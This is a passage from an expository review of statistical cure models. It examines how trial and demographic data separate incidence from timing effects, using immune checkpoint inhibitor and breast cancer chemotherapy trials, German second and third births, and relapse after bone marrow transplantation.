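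At ten years, the combination leads ipilimumab by 24 points and nivolumab leads ipilimumab by 18, the same differences the simple method had estimated from the four-year data. The extrapolated differences, 28.2 and 22.2 points, were less accurate. The differences in incidence between arms were therefore much more robust than the levels within each arm.

The timing result is less certain. With the extrapolated cure fractions, about 9% of the combination's uncured patients were still alive at four years, against 13% on ipilimumab. If ten-year survival is used as the cure fraction instead, the combination has the higher share, 18% against 14%. This comparison covers only one point late in the curve, but it suggests that the slight reversal in timing may depend on counting some patients who died late as cured.

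In *Assessment of Treatment Effects and Long-term Benefits in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Trials*, Filleron, Bachelier and colleagues (2021) object to using cure models for overall survival, because everyone eventually dies. They instead analysed progression-free survival, where the event is growth of the cancer or death, using a model from the same family as the promotion time model. Among patients without a long-term response, the combination did worse than ipilimumab at first and better later in the 2017 data, and better throughout in the 2018 and 2019 data. The 2018 and 2019 result is partly a product of the model, because the selection procedure chose one with no separate timing term for those datasets, and in such a model a higher cure fraction automatically makes the remaining events later. The combination had a higher share of long-term responders in all three datasets.

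### Opposing effects in other trials

The lung cancer trial CheckMate 057, which compared nivolumab with the chemotherapy drug docetaxel in 582 patients, is a clearer case of two effects cancelling. Filleron and colleagues obtained a Cox hazard ratio for progression or death of 0.93 (95% interval 0.77 to 1.11), which looks like no difference. Their cure model estimated 8.5% long-term responders on nivolumab and 3.0% on docetaxel. Among the other patients, those on nivolumab did worse for the first six months. The Cox hazard ratio was not significant in eight of the 23 comparisons in their review. In five of those eight, the cure model showed an effect on timing, and four of the five also had more long-term responders in the experimental arm.

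*Analysis of Cancer Survival Associated With Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors After Statistical Adjustment* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 13 publications comparing checkpoint inhibitors with chemotherapy in lung cancer, urothelial cancer and melanoma. It used a formula that converts a published Cox hazard ratio and survival curve into a difference in the proportion of long-term survivors and a hazard ratio for everyone else. For progression-free survival, the pooled hazard ratio of 0.77 became 1.02 among short-term survivors, and the proportion of long-term survivors was 10 percentage points higher with checkpoint inhibitors. For overall survival, the hazard ratio of 0.75 became 0.86, and the proportion of long-term survivors was 8 points higher.

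Lin and colleagues call the 1.02 a signal of possible harm, but its interval runs from 0.84 to 1.24, so a modest benefit is just as plausible. Some individual trials are more worrying, such as KEYNOTE-045 in urothelial cancer, where the ratio for progression among short-term survivors was 1.34 (1.10 to 1.62). However, the conversion assumes proportional hazards among the uncured, which would be violated by an early disadvantage followed by an advantage, as in CheckMate 057. Lin and colleagues also included only trials whose survival curves flattened in both arms, so their averages may not apply to trials without plateaus.

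### Which tests miss the difference?

The log-rank test is the usual test of whether two survival curves differ. At each event time, it compares the number of events in one arm with the number expected if both arms had the same hazard, then adds up the differences. Since it uses the merged hazard, cured patients affect its result too.

In *A comparative study of two-sample hypothesis tests*, Bi, Ghosh and Selukar (2026) compared seven tests on simulated trials: the log-rank test, three versions that weight some events more heavily, two that adapt to the data, and a test based on a correctly specified mixture cure model. They separately varied the odds ratio for cure from 1 to 1.5 and the hazard ratio among the uncured from 1 down to 0.5. They used 25 to 500 patients per arm and simulated 10,000 datasets for each setting.

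When at least one arm had no cured patients, log-rank-type tests usually had the most power, or chance of detecting a real difference. When both arms had cured patients and the treatment delayed events among the uncured, the power of these tests rose with follow-up and then fell, typically after about 90% of the control arm's uncured patients had experienced the event. The cure-model test kept gaining power and had the most at the longest follow-up, but it was often weaker in short trials.

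Bi and colleagues explain the decline by the hazards shrinking towards zero in both arms. That would explain why power levels off, but in their calculations the expected test score also moves back towards zero, which requires late events to count against the treatment. The product formula shows when this happens. In one of their settings, 20% of the control arm and 27% of the treated arm are cured, and treatment halves the hazard among the uncured. The observed hazard ratio starts at 0.45. It passes 1 once about 94% of the control arm's uncured patients have had the event, because the share of event-free patients who will yet have the event is then more than twice as high in the treated arm. After that, the events that treatment delayed offset some of the earlier evidence in its favour, and the expected score moves back towards zero.

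When the treatment affected only the cure fraction, every test had low power, even with 500 patients per arm and an odds ratio of 1.5. An odds ratio of that size raises a cure fraction of 20% to only 27%.

Bi and colleagues deliberately did not simulate opposing effects. In all their settings the treated arm's survival was at least as good as the control arm's at every date, because they consider that once the curves cross, neither arm is unambiguously better. But their formula for the expected log-rank score also applies to groups A and B, where the effects do oppose each other. With 200 subjects per group, all followed for the same time, a standard approximation gives these chances of a significant result at the 5% level:

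| Follow-up | Power of the log-rank test |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 7% |
| 1.5 years | 5% |
| 2 years | 8% |
| 5 years | 67% |

In this example, which was constructed to be a hard case, the early excess of events in B and the later excess in A cancel out at 1.5 years. The test then rejects only as often as it would for two identical groups, and a larger sample would not help.

### The case for one overall measure

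Opposing effects as strong as these may be uncommon. *Integrating Phase 2 into Phase 3 based on an Intermediate Endpoint* (2019), a paper on the design of a leukaemia trial, examined cure fractions of 0.4 in the control arm and higher in the experimental arm, with hazard ratios of 0.7 or 0.8 among uncured patients. The standard log-rank test had only modestly less power than tests optimized for this situation, and it keeps its false-positive rate even when hazards are not proportional. The paper therefore recommends the log-rank test for the main analysis, but warns that the situation may differ when hazards cross. Filleron and colleagues likewise want the cure model to complement the Cox analysis, not replace it.

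A more basic reason to want a net result is that a patient choosing between ipilimumab and the combination does not know whether either would cure her, so her prospects are those of the whole arm, cured and uncured together. A regulator likewise has to approve or refuse the drug for both groups. Randomization also makes the whole arms comparable, but it does not make the uncured patients in one arm comparable to those in the other.

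But a net measure depends on a choice about how to weigh the two effects. Dobler and Musta (2023), in *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations*, imagine one treatment that cures 20% of patients and leaves the rest with an average of 24 months to live, and another that cures nobody but gives patients an average of 60 months. Measured by mean survival within the first 120 months, the second treatment is better by 16.8 months, but over 240 months the first is better by 7.2. The ranking reverses because the longer window counts more years of the cured patients' lives.

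Dobler and Musta also show that the difference between two survival curves at any date splits exactly into a part from the cure fractions and a part from timing. For group B minus group A at 1.39 years, when the curves cross, the cure fractions contribute +10 percentage points and timing contributes −10. At five years, they contribute about +18 and −3. An investigator can therefore report both the net difference at a chosen date and its components. Dobler and Musta point out that patients may weigh these components differently, since the difference between a cure and ten more years matters much more to a child than to an elderly patient.

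The value scales of the American and European oncology societies already give extra credit for long-term survival. In *Comparison of Long-term Survival Benefits in Trials of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor*, Everest, Shah and Chan (2019) examined 100 randomized trials and found that checkpoint inhibitors did not receive this credit more often than other cancer drugs. They suggest that the scales may capture long-term survival poorly, although the result could also mean that the plateaus in those trials were less distinctive than expected.

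A full assessment of the drugs in CheckMate 067 would also have to include side effects. Severe treatment-related side effects occurred in 59% of patients on the combination and 28% of those on ipilimumab alone, and neither a hazard ratio for death nor a cure fraction measures them.

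## Breast cancer chemotherapy: can a treatment's effect on timing be isolated?

In a trial such as CheckMate 067, randomization makes the treatment arms comparable overall, but not the uncured patients within them, because cure happens after randomization and depends on the treatment. Torrini, Amico and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Bayesian Approach to Causal Cure Models* that comparing the uncured patients directly creates selection bias. A larger trial would not remove this bias.

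### Four kinds of patient

When we compare an older treatment with a newer one, every patient belongs to one of four groups, depending on what would happen to her under each treatment.

| Group | On the older treatment | On the newer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cured | No relapse | No relapse |
| Protected | Relapse | No relapse |
| Harmed | No relapse | Relapse |
| Always-uncured | Relapse | Relapse |

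The treatment a patient receives does not change her group, so comparing the two treatments within a group is causally valid. Only the always-uncured relapse under both treatments, so they are the only patients whose relapse the newer treatment could make earlier or later. But each patient receives only one treatment, so we never observe her group. If she relapses on the newer treatment, she is either harmed or always-uncured. If she relapses on the older one, she is either protected or always-uncured. A censored patient could belong to any of the four groups.

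Suppose 60 of every 100 patients relapse on the older drug, 30 at 12 months and 30 at 36 months. The newer drug cures all the patients who would have relapsed at 36 months and has no effect on those who relapse at 12. The average time to relapse among uncured patients is then 24 months on the older drug and 12 months on the newer one. The newer drug appears to halve the time to relapse, although no patient relapses earlier on it. If it had instead cured the patients who would have relapsed at 12 months, the average would have risen to 36 months, and the drug would have appeared to delay relapses that it did not affect.

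Researchers still often compare uncured patients directly. *Double Variable Importance Matching to Estimate Distinct Causal Effects on Event Probability* (Li, Lanners and Engelhard, 2026) defines a treatment's effect on timing as the difference in average event time between patients who would have the event with the treatment and those who would have it without. It first matches patients on the covariates that best predict timing. This helps, but patients with the same covariates may still differ in ways that affect both cure and timing. The paper illustrates the idea with hypothetical survival curves for a treatment that raises the cure fraction and shortens the average event time. The drug that cures slow relapsers would produce the same pattern without harming anyone.

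In *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects*, Cipriani, Fiocco and colleagues (2026) interpret the latency part of a cure model as the "life-prolonging" effect of a covariate. For a treatment, this interpretation is correct only if the selection problem is negligible. Dobler and Musta, who also compare the average survival of uncured patients, acknowledge that their measure is hard to interpret causally.

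### Splitting the gain in event-free time

Linero, Rubio and Basak (2026), in *Bayesian Causal Machine Learning for Cure Models*, avoid part of the problem by starting with event-free time up to a chosen horizon t, which is defined for every patient. With a horizon of 60 months, a patient who relapses at month 12 contributes 12 months, and a patient who is still well at month 60 contributes 60, whether or not she is cured. The average of these times is the restricted mean survival time, which equals the area under the survival curve up to t. Because it includes everyone in the arm, the difference between two randomized arms is a causal effect.

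If p is the incidence and m is the average event-free time up to t among patients who are not cured, the restricted mean for an arm is

(1 − p)·t + p·m.

In the example, this is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 24 = 38.4 months for the older drug and 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 12 = 45.6 months for the newer one. The 7.2-month gain is correct because the 30% of patients who relapse slowly on the older drug each gain 24 months within the horizon.

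Linero and colleagues divide this gain into two parts, with the subscript 0 for the older treatment and 1 for the newer one:

cure part = (p₀ − p₁)·(t − (m₀ + m₁)/2)

timing part = (m₁ − m₀)·(p₀ + p₁)/2.

The cure part is the gain from changing the incidence while leaving the relapse times alone. Lowering the incidence from 60% to 30% adds 0.3 × (60 − 24) = 10.8 months if we use the older drug's relapse times, and 0.3 × (60 − 12) = 14.4 months if we use the newer drug's. Neither choice is clearly better, so the formula takes the average, 12.6 months. The same averaging gives a timing part of (12 − 24) × 0.45 = −5.4 months. The two parts add up to 7.2 months, the difference between the restricted means. They add up to this difference for any values, because the sum of the two formulas simplifies to (p₀ − p₁)·t + p₁m₁ − p₀m₀.

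The averaging is a convention, and other conventions give different splits. When the curves for groups A and B cross, Dobler and Musta's split is +10 and −10 percentage points, but using the other group's event times would have made it +15 and −15.

The comparison also depends on the time horizon. In an example from Dobler and Musta, a curative treatment does worse than its rival over 120 months but better over 240. The timing part is −32.4 months at both horizons, while the cure part grows from +15.6 to +39.6 months. Once all the uncured patients have had the event, a longer horizon increases only the cure part.

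### When does the timing part measure timing?

The timing part in the example is −5.4 months, even though the newer drug did not make any relapse happen sooner. The parts of the split sum to the total effect, but the split does not solve the selection problem. The table adds two drugs that also halve the incidence from 60% to 30%. One cures half of the fast relapsers and half of the slow ones. The other does the same and delays the remaining relapses by six months.

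| Result, in months (horizon of 60 months) | Cures the slow relapsers | Cures half of each kind | Cures half of each kind and delays the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 7.2 | 10.8 | 12.6 |
| Cure part | 12.6 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Timing part | −5.4 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Simple latency effect | −10.8 | −7.2 | −5.4 |
| Actual delay among the always-uncured | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The last two drugs have timing parts with the right sign because the patients they cure would have relapsed, on average, at the same time as the patients they fail to cure. Linero and colleagues prove that the timing part is proportional to the actual delay under two conditions. First, the newer treatment must not harm anyone, meaning that no patient who would have been cured on the older treatment relapses on the newer one. Second, among patients with the same covariates, the protected and the always-uncured must have the same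 average relapse time on the older treatment, up to the horizon. If the treatment has no effect on cure, the second condition is unnecessary, because without harmed patients there are no protected ones either.

If nobody is harmed but the second condition fails, the timing part equals

(p₀ + p₁)/2 × [d + (b_A − b_P)·(p₀ − p₁)/p₀],

where d is the average delay among the always-uncured, and b_A and b_P are the average relapse times of the always-uncured and the protected on the older treatment. For the drug that cures slow relapsers, this is 0.45 × [0 + (12 − 36) × 0.5], or −5.4, so the whole timing part is selection bias. For the drug that delays relapses, it is 0.45 × 6 = 2.7. We would have to divide by the average incidence to recover the six months.

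The second condition can't be checked directly, because it concerns what would have happened to the same patients on another treatment. It is more plausible when the analysis includes covariates that predict both cure and relapse time. Linero and colleagues suggest varying the gap b_A − b_P over a plausible range but don't do so. Without the extra conditions, they regard the cure and timing parts as standardized comparisons of survival distributions, not as literal mechanisms.

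The "simple latency effect" in the table is an earlier candidate that they reject. It compares p·m, the average time patients in each arm spend event-free but uncured, and attributes the rest of the gain, (p₀ − p₁)·t, to cure. If a new drug cures a patient who would have relapsed on the older one, cure is credited with her full 60 months, although she would have been well for some of them anyway. Those months also drop out of the uncured total. The measure is a valid causal effect, but a drug can score badly on it just by curing people. For this reason it is negative for all three drugs, including the one that delays relapse.

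### CALGB 40101

CALGB 40101 was a chemotherapy trial in women with operable breast cancer that had spread to no more than three armpit lymph nodes. In *Comparison of Doxorubicin and Cyclophosphamide Versus Single-Agent Paclitaxel As Adjuvant Therapy*, Shulman, Berry and colleagues (2014) examined whether paclitaxel alone could replace a more toxic combination of doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide. According to The ASCO Post, 3,871 women joined between 2002 and 2010. Investigators randomly assigned 1,931 to the combination and 1,940 to paclitaxel, and assigned women in each group to four or six cycles. Women on the combination received both drugs every two or three weeks. The paclitaxel schedules included weekly doses for 12 or 18 weeks.

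The trial tested whether paclitaxel was non-inferior to the combination, which required the upper 95% confidence bound for its hazard ratio to be below 1.30. After a median follow-up of 6.1 years, the hazard ratio for relapse-free survival was 1.26 in favour of the combination, as The Hospitalist reported, and the trial failed to establish non-inferiority. MDedge's *Single agent paclitaxel fails noninferiority trial* reports that, at five years, relapse-free survival was three percentage points higher with the combination and overall survival was one point higher. Neither the hazard ratio nor the five-year difference shows whether the combination prevented relapses or delayed them.

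Linero and colleagues reanalysed disease-free survival in the 3,864 women with complete covariates. Their model sums many small decision trees and uses the promotion time form, but it lets the shape of the event-time distribution vary with treatment and covariates, so a higher cure rate does not have to come with later relapses. They set the horizon at 115 months, just after the last observed event, and treated women who remained disease-free past that point as cured. The table compares their results with those from three other methods. The accelerated failure time model assumes that treatment stretches or compresses event times, and it has no cured group. The causal survival forest, also based on decision trees, does not model cure explicitly. Negative numbers favour the combination, and the brackets contain 95% intervals.

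| Method | Event-free time up to 115 months, paclitaxel minus combination | Cure fraction, paclitaxel minus combination |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier curves | −2.39 months (−4.31 to −0.47) | −4.7 points (−10.7 to 1.3) |
| Bayesian cure model | −2.24 months (−4.14 to −0.33) | −3.9 points (−7.3 to −0.4) |
| Accelerated failure time model | −1.94 months (−3.86 to −0.06) | −2.8 points (−5.7 to −0.1) |
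| Causal survival forest | −3.39 months (−7.72 to 0.93) | −7.9 points (−17.9 to 2.2) |

In the Bayesian cure model, the timing part was indistinguishable from zero. Linero and colleagues conclude that paclitaxel did worse mainly because it cured fewer women, not because uncured women relapsed sooner on it. They plot the two parts over time without giving numbers, but their formula allows a rough check. If the uncured women's relapses were spread evenly over the 115 months, their average relapse time would be 57.5 months, and a cure difference of 3.9 points would account for 0.039 × (115 − 57.5) = 2.24 months, which is the whole difference. If the average relapse time were 45 months, the cure part would be −2.7 months and the timing part +0.5. If it were 70 months, they would be −1.8 and −0.5.

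So the conclusion is plausible, but a near-zero timing part does not rule out a meaningful delay among the women who relapse, because it is averaged over all patients, most of whom may never relapse. If a quarter of the women were uncured, a timing part of half a month would correspond to a two-month difference in average relapse time among them. Linero and colleagues also report substantial uncertainty about the timing part.

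The cure difference is also less certain than it appears from the model's interval. The Kaplan–Meier interval, which depends on fewer assumptions, includes zero. All the estimates treat month 115 as the end of the risk period, so if the combination had only postponed some patients' relapses beyond that month, the analysis would count those patients as cured. The paper's simulations provide some support for the method. When half of the subjects were cured, the intervals from one version of the model contained the true cure effect in 92% to 96% of datasets. The simulations tested the overall gain and the cure effect, but not the timing part.

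Selection bias is probably a smaller problem here than in the invented example because the cure fractions are so close. The formula requires us to treat the combination as the newer treatment and assume that it harms nobody. About 3.9% of women would then be protected. Even if their average relapse time on paclitaxel differed by a year from that of the always-uncured, the timing part would be off by less than 0.039 × 12, or about half a month. But the regimens contain different drugs, so some tumours might respond only to paclitaxel and others only to the combination. If the combination protected 10% of women and harmed 6%, the net difference would still be about 4 points, but the bias could be larger because many more women would be uncured in only one arm.

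### Estimating the effect on the always-uncured

Another approach estimates the delay among the always-uncured directly. Wang, Deng and Zhou (2024), in *Causal inference for time-to-event data with a cured subpopulation*, propose two measures for this group, the difference in the risk of the event at each time and the difference in mean survival time. They applied these measures to an observational study of transplants for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. Their method also has to restrict harm, so it assumes that patients with the same covariates may include protected patients or harmed patients, but not both. Under this assumption, the two cure fractions determine the size of each group.

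Uncured patients on the older treatment are a mixture of protected and always-uncured patients, so the two groups' relapse times still have to be separated. Wang and colleagues do this with what they call a substitutional variable, which affects which group a patient belongs to but not relapse times within a group. In the example of the drug that cures slow relapsers, a blood marker could be such a variable. Among uncured patients on the older drug, three-quarters of those with the marker and one-quarter of those without it might be always-uncured. Relapse times would then average 18 months with the marker and 30 months without it. Since a 50-point increase in the always-uncured share lowers the average by 12 months, going from 75% to 100% would lower it by 6 months, from 18 to 12. This matches the average on the newer drug, so the method correctly finds no effect on timing.

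A substitutional variable may be hard to find. It would have to predict whether a drug cures a patient without being related to how fast her tumour grows, and many biological features probably predict both. Torrini and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026, therefore modelled all four groups and their relapse times without choosing such a variable. Their Bayesian method combines prior assumptions with data to produce a probability distribution for each quantity. In simulations with 2,000 subjects, it performed about as well as the method of Wang and colleagues when that method's assumptions held, and better when the substitutional variable was invalid. With 100 subjects, its estimates generally varied less than those from Wang's method. Neither method was robust when the simulated data contained both protected and harmed patients with the same covariates, although the Bayesian model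 does not have to rule this out.

The Bayesian method can produce an estimate even when the data alone would not determine one, so the estimate may depend partly on the priors and the model's assumed form. Torrini and colleagues prove that a Cox model for the relapse times can replace the substitutional variable, but the proof requires more than four continuous covariates, and only two of the 12 covariates listed for their application are continuous.

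That application uses a trial of 293 patients with respiratory failure after abdominal surgery. Investigators assigned 148 to non-invasive ventilation, which supports breathing through a mask, and 145 to standard oxygen. The event was reintubation or death within 30 days. The model classified about 52% of the patients as always-cured, 42% as always-uncured and 6% as protected. Ventilation delayed the event by an estimated 1.2 days in the always-uncured group, but the 95% interval ran from −0.64 to 3.02 days.

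Torrini and colleagues also combine the protected and the always-uncured patients and find a clearer gain of 3.85 days (1.14 to 7.29). The protected patients make up only about one-eighth of the combined group but account for roughly three-quarters of the gain, so the gain is mostly an effect on incidence.

The estimated difference in cure fractions was 6 percentage points, with an interval of 1 to 13. An interval above zero is weak evidence here that ventilation prevents reintubation or death, because the main analysis assumed that ventilation harmed nobody, so the difference could not have been negative. Torrini and colleagues repeated the analysis without this assumption and report that their conclusions were quite robust.

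## Second and third births: delay without abandonment

When the number of births in a country falls, women may be having fewer children over their lives, or the same number later. Demographers call the number of children "quantum" and their timing "tempo". These correspond to incidence and latency in a cure model.

Annual birth counts cannot distinguish delayed births from births that never happen. Suppose each cohort (the women born in one year) has 1,000 members and each woman has one child at age 28, so there are 1,000 births a year. If each new cohort then has its children a tenth of a year later in life than the one before, successive cohorts' births are 1.1 years apart. Annual births fall to 1,000/1.1, or about 909, although every woman still has a child. Annual births would also be 909 if 91 women in each cohort had no children and the rest still gave birth at 28. The counts differ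 only once the age at birth stops rising, when they return to 1,000 in the first case but stay at 909 in the second.

Fertility in a given year is usually measured by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if that year's birth rates applied throughout her life. Bremhorst, Kreyenfeld and Lambert (2016), in *Fertility progression in Germany*, report that this rate fell rapidly in western Germany in the late 1960s and then stayed at around 1.4. The number of children women actually had fell gradually, from 2.1 for those born in 1930 to 1.5 for those born around 1965. Most of the decline therefore came from women having fewer children rather than having them later, but nobody could confirm this until the later cohorts had finished having children. In eastern Germany the annual rate dropped below one after reunification and later climbed back to the western level,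 as it would if women had temporarily postponed births.

### The German panel

Standard event-time models of births are ambiguous in a similar way. In most western European countries, such models had shown relatively high rates of second and third births among highly educated women, but a hazard ratio above 1 fits two explanations. These women might be more likely to have another child, perhaps because they can afford one. They might also have their children closer together to shorten the interruption to their careers, as the demographer Ní Bhrolcháin suggested in 1986.

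Bremhorst and colleagues tried to separate whether women have another child from when they have it, using data up to 2013 from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed a representative sample every year since 1984. They included only German women born and living in western Germany who had a first or second child after joining the panel. Of 1,406 mothers with one child, 674 had a second while under observation. Of 1,186 mothers with two, 219 had a third. The study followed each woman for at most 15 years after the previous birth, and for less if she left the survey or the data ended.

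The Kaplan–Meier curve for second births levels off, and about 65% of mothers had a second child by the time the first was ten. For third births, the share is about 25%. The covariates include the education of the mother and her partner, her age at first birth and the calendar year. Education is low (less than a vocational qualification), medium (a vocational qualification) or high (a university or college degree). All covariates keep the value they had at the previous birth.

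### What the timing coefficient means

This is a promotion time model, but covariates enter both θ and F, so a group can have more births without having them sooner. Bremhorst and colleagues interpret the formula in terms of births. After each birth, a woman has a random number of potential arguments for another child, with an average of θ. Each argument takes a random time, with distribution F, to become convincing, and the first to do so leads to a birth. Women with no arguments have no further children.

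A positive incidence coefficient raises θ, the expected number of arguments. The timing coefficient changes how quickly each single argument becomes convincing. Unlike the latency coefficient in a mixture cure model, it does not measure the hazard ratio among women who will have another child. Timing among those women also depends on θ, because the first argument tends to become convincing sooner when there are more of them.

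The table shows the main coefficients for second births, with standard errors in brackets.

| Covariate | Incidence | Timing | Ordinary Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first birth, per year | −0.082 (0.012) | 0.031 (0.017) | −0.073 (0.010) |
| Low education, against medium | −0.330 (0.120) | 0.242 (0.145) | −0.240 (0.112) |
| High education, against medium | 0.443 (0.159) | −0.277 (0.202) | 0.336 (0.123) |
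| Partner with low education | 0.036 (0.151) | −0.093 (0.187) | 0.001 (0.131) |
| Partner with high education | 0.290 (0.134) | 0.259 (0.169) | 0.399 (0.116) |
| No partner or education unknown | −0.209 (0.118) | −0.037 (0.146) | −0.244 (0.105) |

For a woman who had her first child at 30 and whose partner has a medium education, the estimated probability of a second child is 48% if her own education is low, 59% if it is medium and 75% if it is high. It is about 85% if both partners have degrees. Age at first birth has a similarly large effect. If both partners have a medium education, the coefficients imply a probability of 74% after a first birth at 25 and 45% after one at 35.

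The timing effects are much weaker. Only those for low education and age at first birth are significant, and only at the 10% level. In the fitted model, by the time half of the medium-educated women who will have a second child have had it, so have 55% of the low-educated and 47% of the highly educated women who will have one. If the timing coefficient for low education were zero, the low-educated women would have their second child slightly later than the medium-educated, with 47% having had it by that point, because they have fewer arguments on average.

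### How a Cox model reads the same births

An ordinary Cox model gives highly educated mothers a hazard ratio of 1.40 relative to the medium group. In the promotion time model, this reflects more second births, with no sign that they come sooner, though an analyst with only the Cox ratio could easily take it as support for closely spaced births among women with careers. For low education, the Cox ratio of 0.79 could mean fewer second births or later ones. In the fitted promotion time model, the ratio is 0.92 just after the first birth, 0.80 when half of the medium group's second births have happened and 0.55 when nine-tenths have. As with groups A and B, the difference in incidence lowers the ratio over time.

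The merged hazard also distorts the timing. The second-birth rate peaked two to three years after the first birth among all mothers of one child, but at about three and a half years among those who would have a second. The overall rate starts to fall earlier because it includes the women who will stop at one child. Bremhorst and colleagues point out that the correct curve depends on why these women never had a second child. Those who were biologically unable to were never at risk and should not count, but those who wanted one and never got round to it were at risk all along.

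For third births, the partner's education matters more than the mother's. Women whose partner has a low or high level of education are more likely to have a third child than women whose partner has a medium level. The Cox model also shows higher rates for both groups. The probability of a third child is 13% for couples with a medium education, 25% if both partners have a low education and 27% if both have degrees. The data contain too few third births to reveal much about timing.

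Highly educated women in Germany are more likely to remain childless, so those who do have a first child may be unusually keen on family life. Because the comparison includes only mothers, it is not evidence that a degree makes a woman want more children.

### When education changes after the first birth

Some women are still studying when they have their first child. Lambert and Bremhorst (2019), in *Inclusion of time-varying covariates in cure survival models*, therefore reanalysed the panel, allowing education and partnership to change over time. Whenever either changes, their model replaces the woman's arguments with a new set and starts measuring time from zero again. It also includes a random effect for unobserved differences in women's inclination to have another child.

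In this version, high education has an incidence coefficient of 1.076 (standard error 0.324) and a timing coefficient of −0.921 (0.339). Lambert and Bremhorst conclude that highly educated women are more likely to have a second child but wait longer for it, the opposite of the career hypothesis. They contrast this with the earlier study, which ignored the possibility that some mothers were still studying. That is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because only 4.4% of the mothers who had a second child changed their own education level between the two births. The random effect and the restarted clock may also have changed the coefficient, especially as about 19% of these mothers changed partners or had a partner whose education changed.

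The delay is also smaller than the estimate of −0.921 suggests. A highly educated woman's arguments each become convincing at only 40% of the usual rate, but she has almost three times as many of them. For women with an average unobserved inclination, these effects nearly cancel. By the time half of the medium-educated women who will have a second child have had it, so have 49% of the highly educated women who will. The delay averaged over all women could be larger, depending on how much their inclinations vary. The evidence that highly educated mothers do not give up on having a second child is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they delay it.

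### A known end to the period at risk

Childbearing ends at a roughly known age, so a woman who is childless at 45 will almost certainly remain so, whereas a patient who is well after five years may still relapse. Lambert and Kreyenfeld (2023) relied on this in their study of first births, *Exogenous time-varying covariates in double additive cure survival model*, which was published in peer-reviewed form in 2025. Their sample, drawn from German pension registers, contains 15,248 West German women born between 1950 and 1974 who were childless at 20. They followed each woman month by month until her first pregnancy or her 45th birthday and counted those still childless at 45 as "cured".

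| Women born in | Mother by 45 | Childless at 45 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–54 | 78.4% | 21.4% | 0.2% |
| 1955–59 | 73.8% | 25.7% | 0.5% |
| 1960–64 | 72.2% | 26.3% | 1.5% |
| 1965–69 | 71.2% | 26.2% | 2.6% |
| 1970–74 | 68.6% | 28.1% | 3.3% |

These figures show a change in incidence without any cure model. Even if every woman with an unknown outcome in the oldest group stayed childless and every one in the youngest group had a child, childlessness would still have risen from 21.6% to 28.1%. The panel data on second births are far less conclusive. Because 52% of the mothers had no second child when observation ended, the data alone show only that between 48% and 100% would eventually have one. Bremhorst and colleagues had to use the plateau to narrow this range, with a latency curve that they forced to reach zero by the end of follow-up.

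A larger sample does not remove this problem. *Non-parametric cure models through extreme-value tail estimation* (2025) studies second births using 53,558 observations from the Norwegian birth registry, and still describes the distinction between mothers who stop at one child and those who are censored as "delicate". Knowing that a woman has passed the age limit helps more. The limit also gives the latency curve a natural end, which the tonsil data lacked.

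With the final outcomes nearly complete, Lambert and Kreyenfeld could study the effects of earnings, which change from month to month. In their model, a woman's current earnings affect her current chance of a first pregnancy. A few years of low earnings reduce that chance only during those years, and she may have a child later if she earns more. An incidence effect therefore describes the probability of ever having a child only for a woman whose earnings stay the same. If her earnings change, it can also delay a birth.

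Among employed women born in the 1950s, those with low earnings were more likely to become mothers, and did so younger. Among those born from 1965 onwards, low earnings instead reduced the chance of a first child. Lambert and Kreyenfeld also estimated birth patterns for four typical careers and found that the differences between careers shrank over time, while women with low and medium earnings increasingly postponed their first child. They conclude that childlessness is now similar at all earnings levels and that insufficient earnings mainly delay motherhood.

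They suggest that an earnings-related parental leave benefit, introduced in 2007, may explain the new pattern, because it rewards women who establish themselves at work before having children. But something earlier must have contributed, because the association began to change with the women born in 1960–64, who were at least 42 when the reform took effect. Even the youngest women in the sample were already 32 or 33.

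Knowing who eventually had a child does not solve the selection problem, because it does not make mothers in different earnings groups comparable. Researchers also cannot directly observe the incidence for women who are 30 today until about 15 years from now. Until then, any estimate has to rely on a model or on the behaviour of older cohorts.

A loan's term has a similar role in credit risk, since a borrower who has made the last payment can no longer default. Lambert and Kreyenfeld mention a 2019 cure model by Dirick and colleagues in which whether borrowers default depends on fixed characteristics, and changing economic conditions affect only when they default. In such a model, a recession can bring defaults forward but cannot cause additional ones. A lender could test that assumption by comparing loans that ran to the end of their term in good and bad years.

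## Relapse after bone marrow transplantation: when the separation misleads

Childbearing ends at a known age, and few women die before reaching it. By contrast, there is no known time after a bone marrow transplant when leukaemia can no longer relapse, and many patients die of something else first. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) use transplant data to argue that cure models should rarely be the method of choice in medicine.

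They argue that if the event includes death from any cause, nobody is cured. If the event excludes death, death becomes a competing event, and a cure model that treats the dead as censored describes a world in which nobody dies before relapsing. They also show that a plateau can appear without any cure, and that the incidence coefficient depends on an assumption about timing that is hard to check.

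### Dying in remission

Suppose ten patients are in remission, with no detectable sign of leukaemia. Four die in remission in the first year, three of the other six relapse in the second, and the last three stay well. Three of the ten patients have relapsed. A Kaplan–Meier curve that counts the four deaths as censored puts the probability of relapse at 3/6, or 50%, because censoring treats the patients who died as if they could still relapse. The Aalen–Johansen estimator, the standard method for competing events, multiplies the proportion still at risk (6/10) by the proportion of those who then relapsed (3/6), which gives 30%.

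The real data cover 1,406 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, of whom 836 were over 30. During follow-up, 154 relapsed and 343 died in remission. With deaths counted as censored, the Kaplan–Meier curves for relapse level off after about 120 months, at 84.7% for the younger patients and 86.6% for the older ones. Putter and Andersen fitted a mixture cure model whose logistic part describes the probability of cure, so a positive coefficient means fewer relapses. The coefficient for age over 30 was 0.243 (standard error 0.148), so the estimated odds of cure were 1.28 times as high for the older patients. Among patients who relapse, the estimated timing was practically the same in both age groups. The age effect on cure is not significant, but it suggests that older patients are cured somewhat more often.

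They then estimated a separate hazard for each event among patients still alive and in remission. For death in remission, the log hazard ratio for age over 30 was 0.774 (standard error 0.124), so older patients died at 2.17 times the rate of younger ones (95% interval 1.70 to 2.76). For relapse, the log hazard ratio was −0.203, so older patients relapsed at a slightly lower rate.

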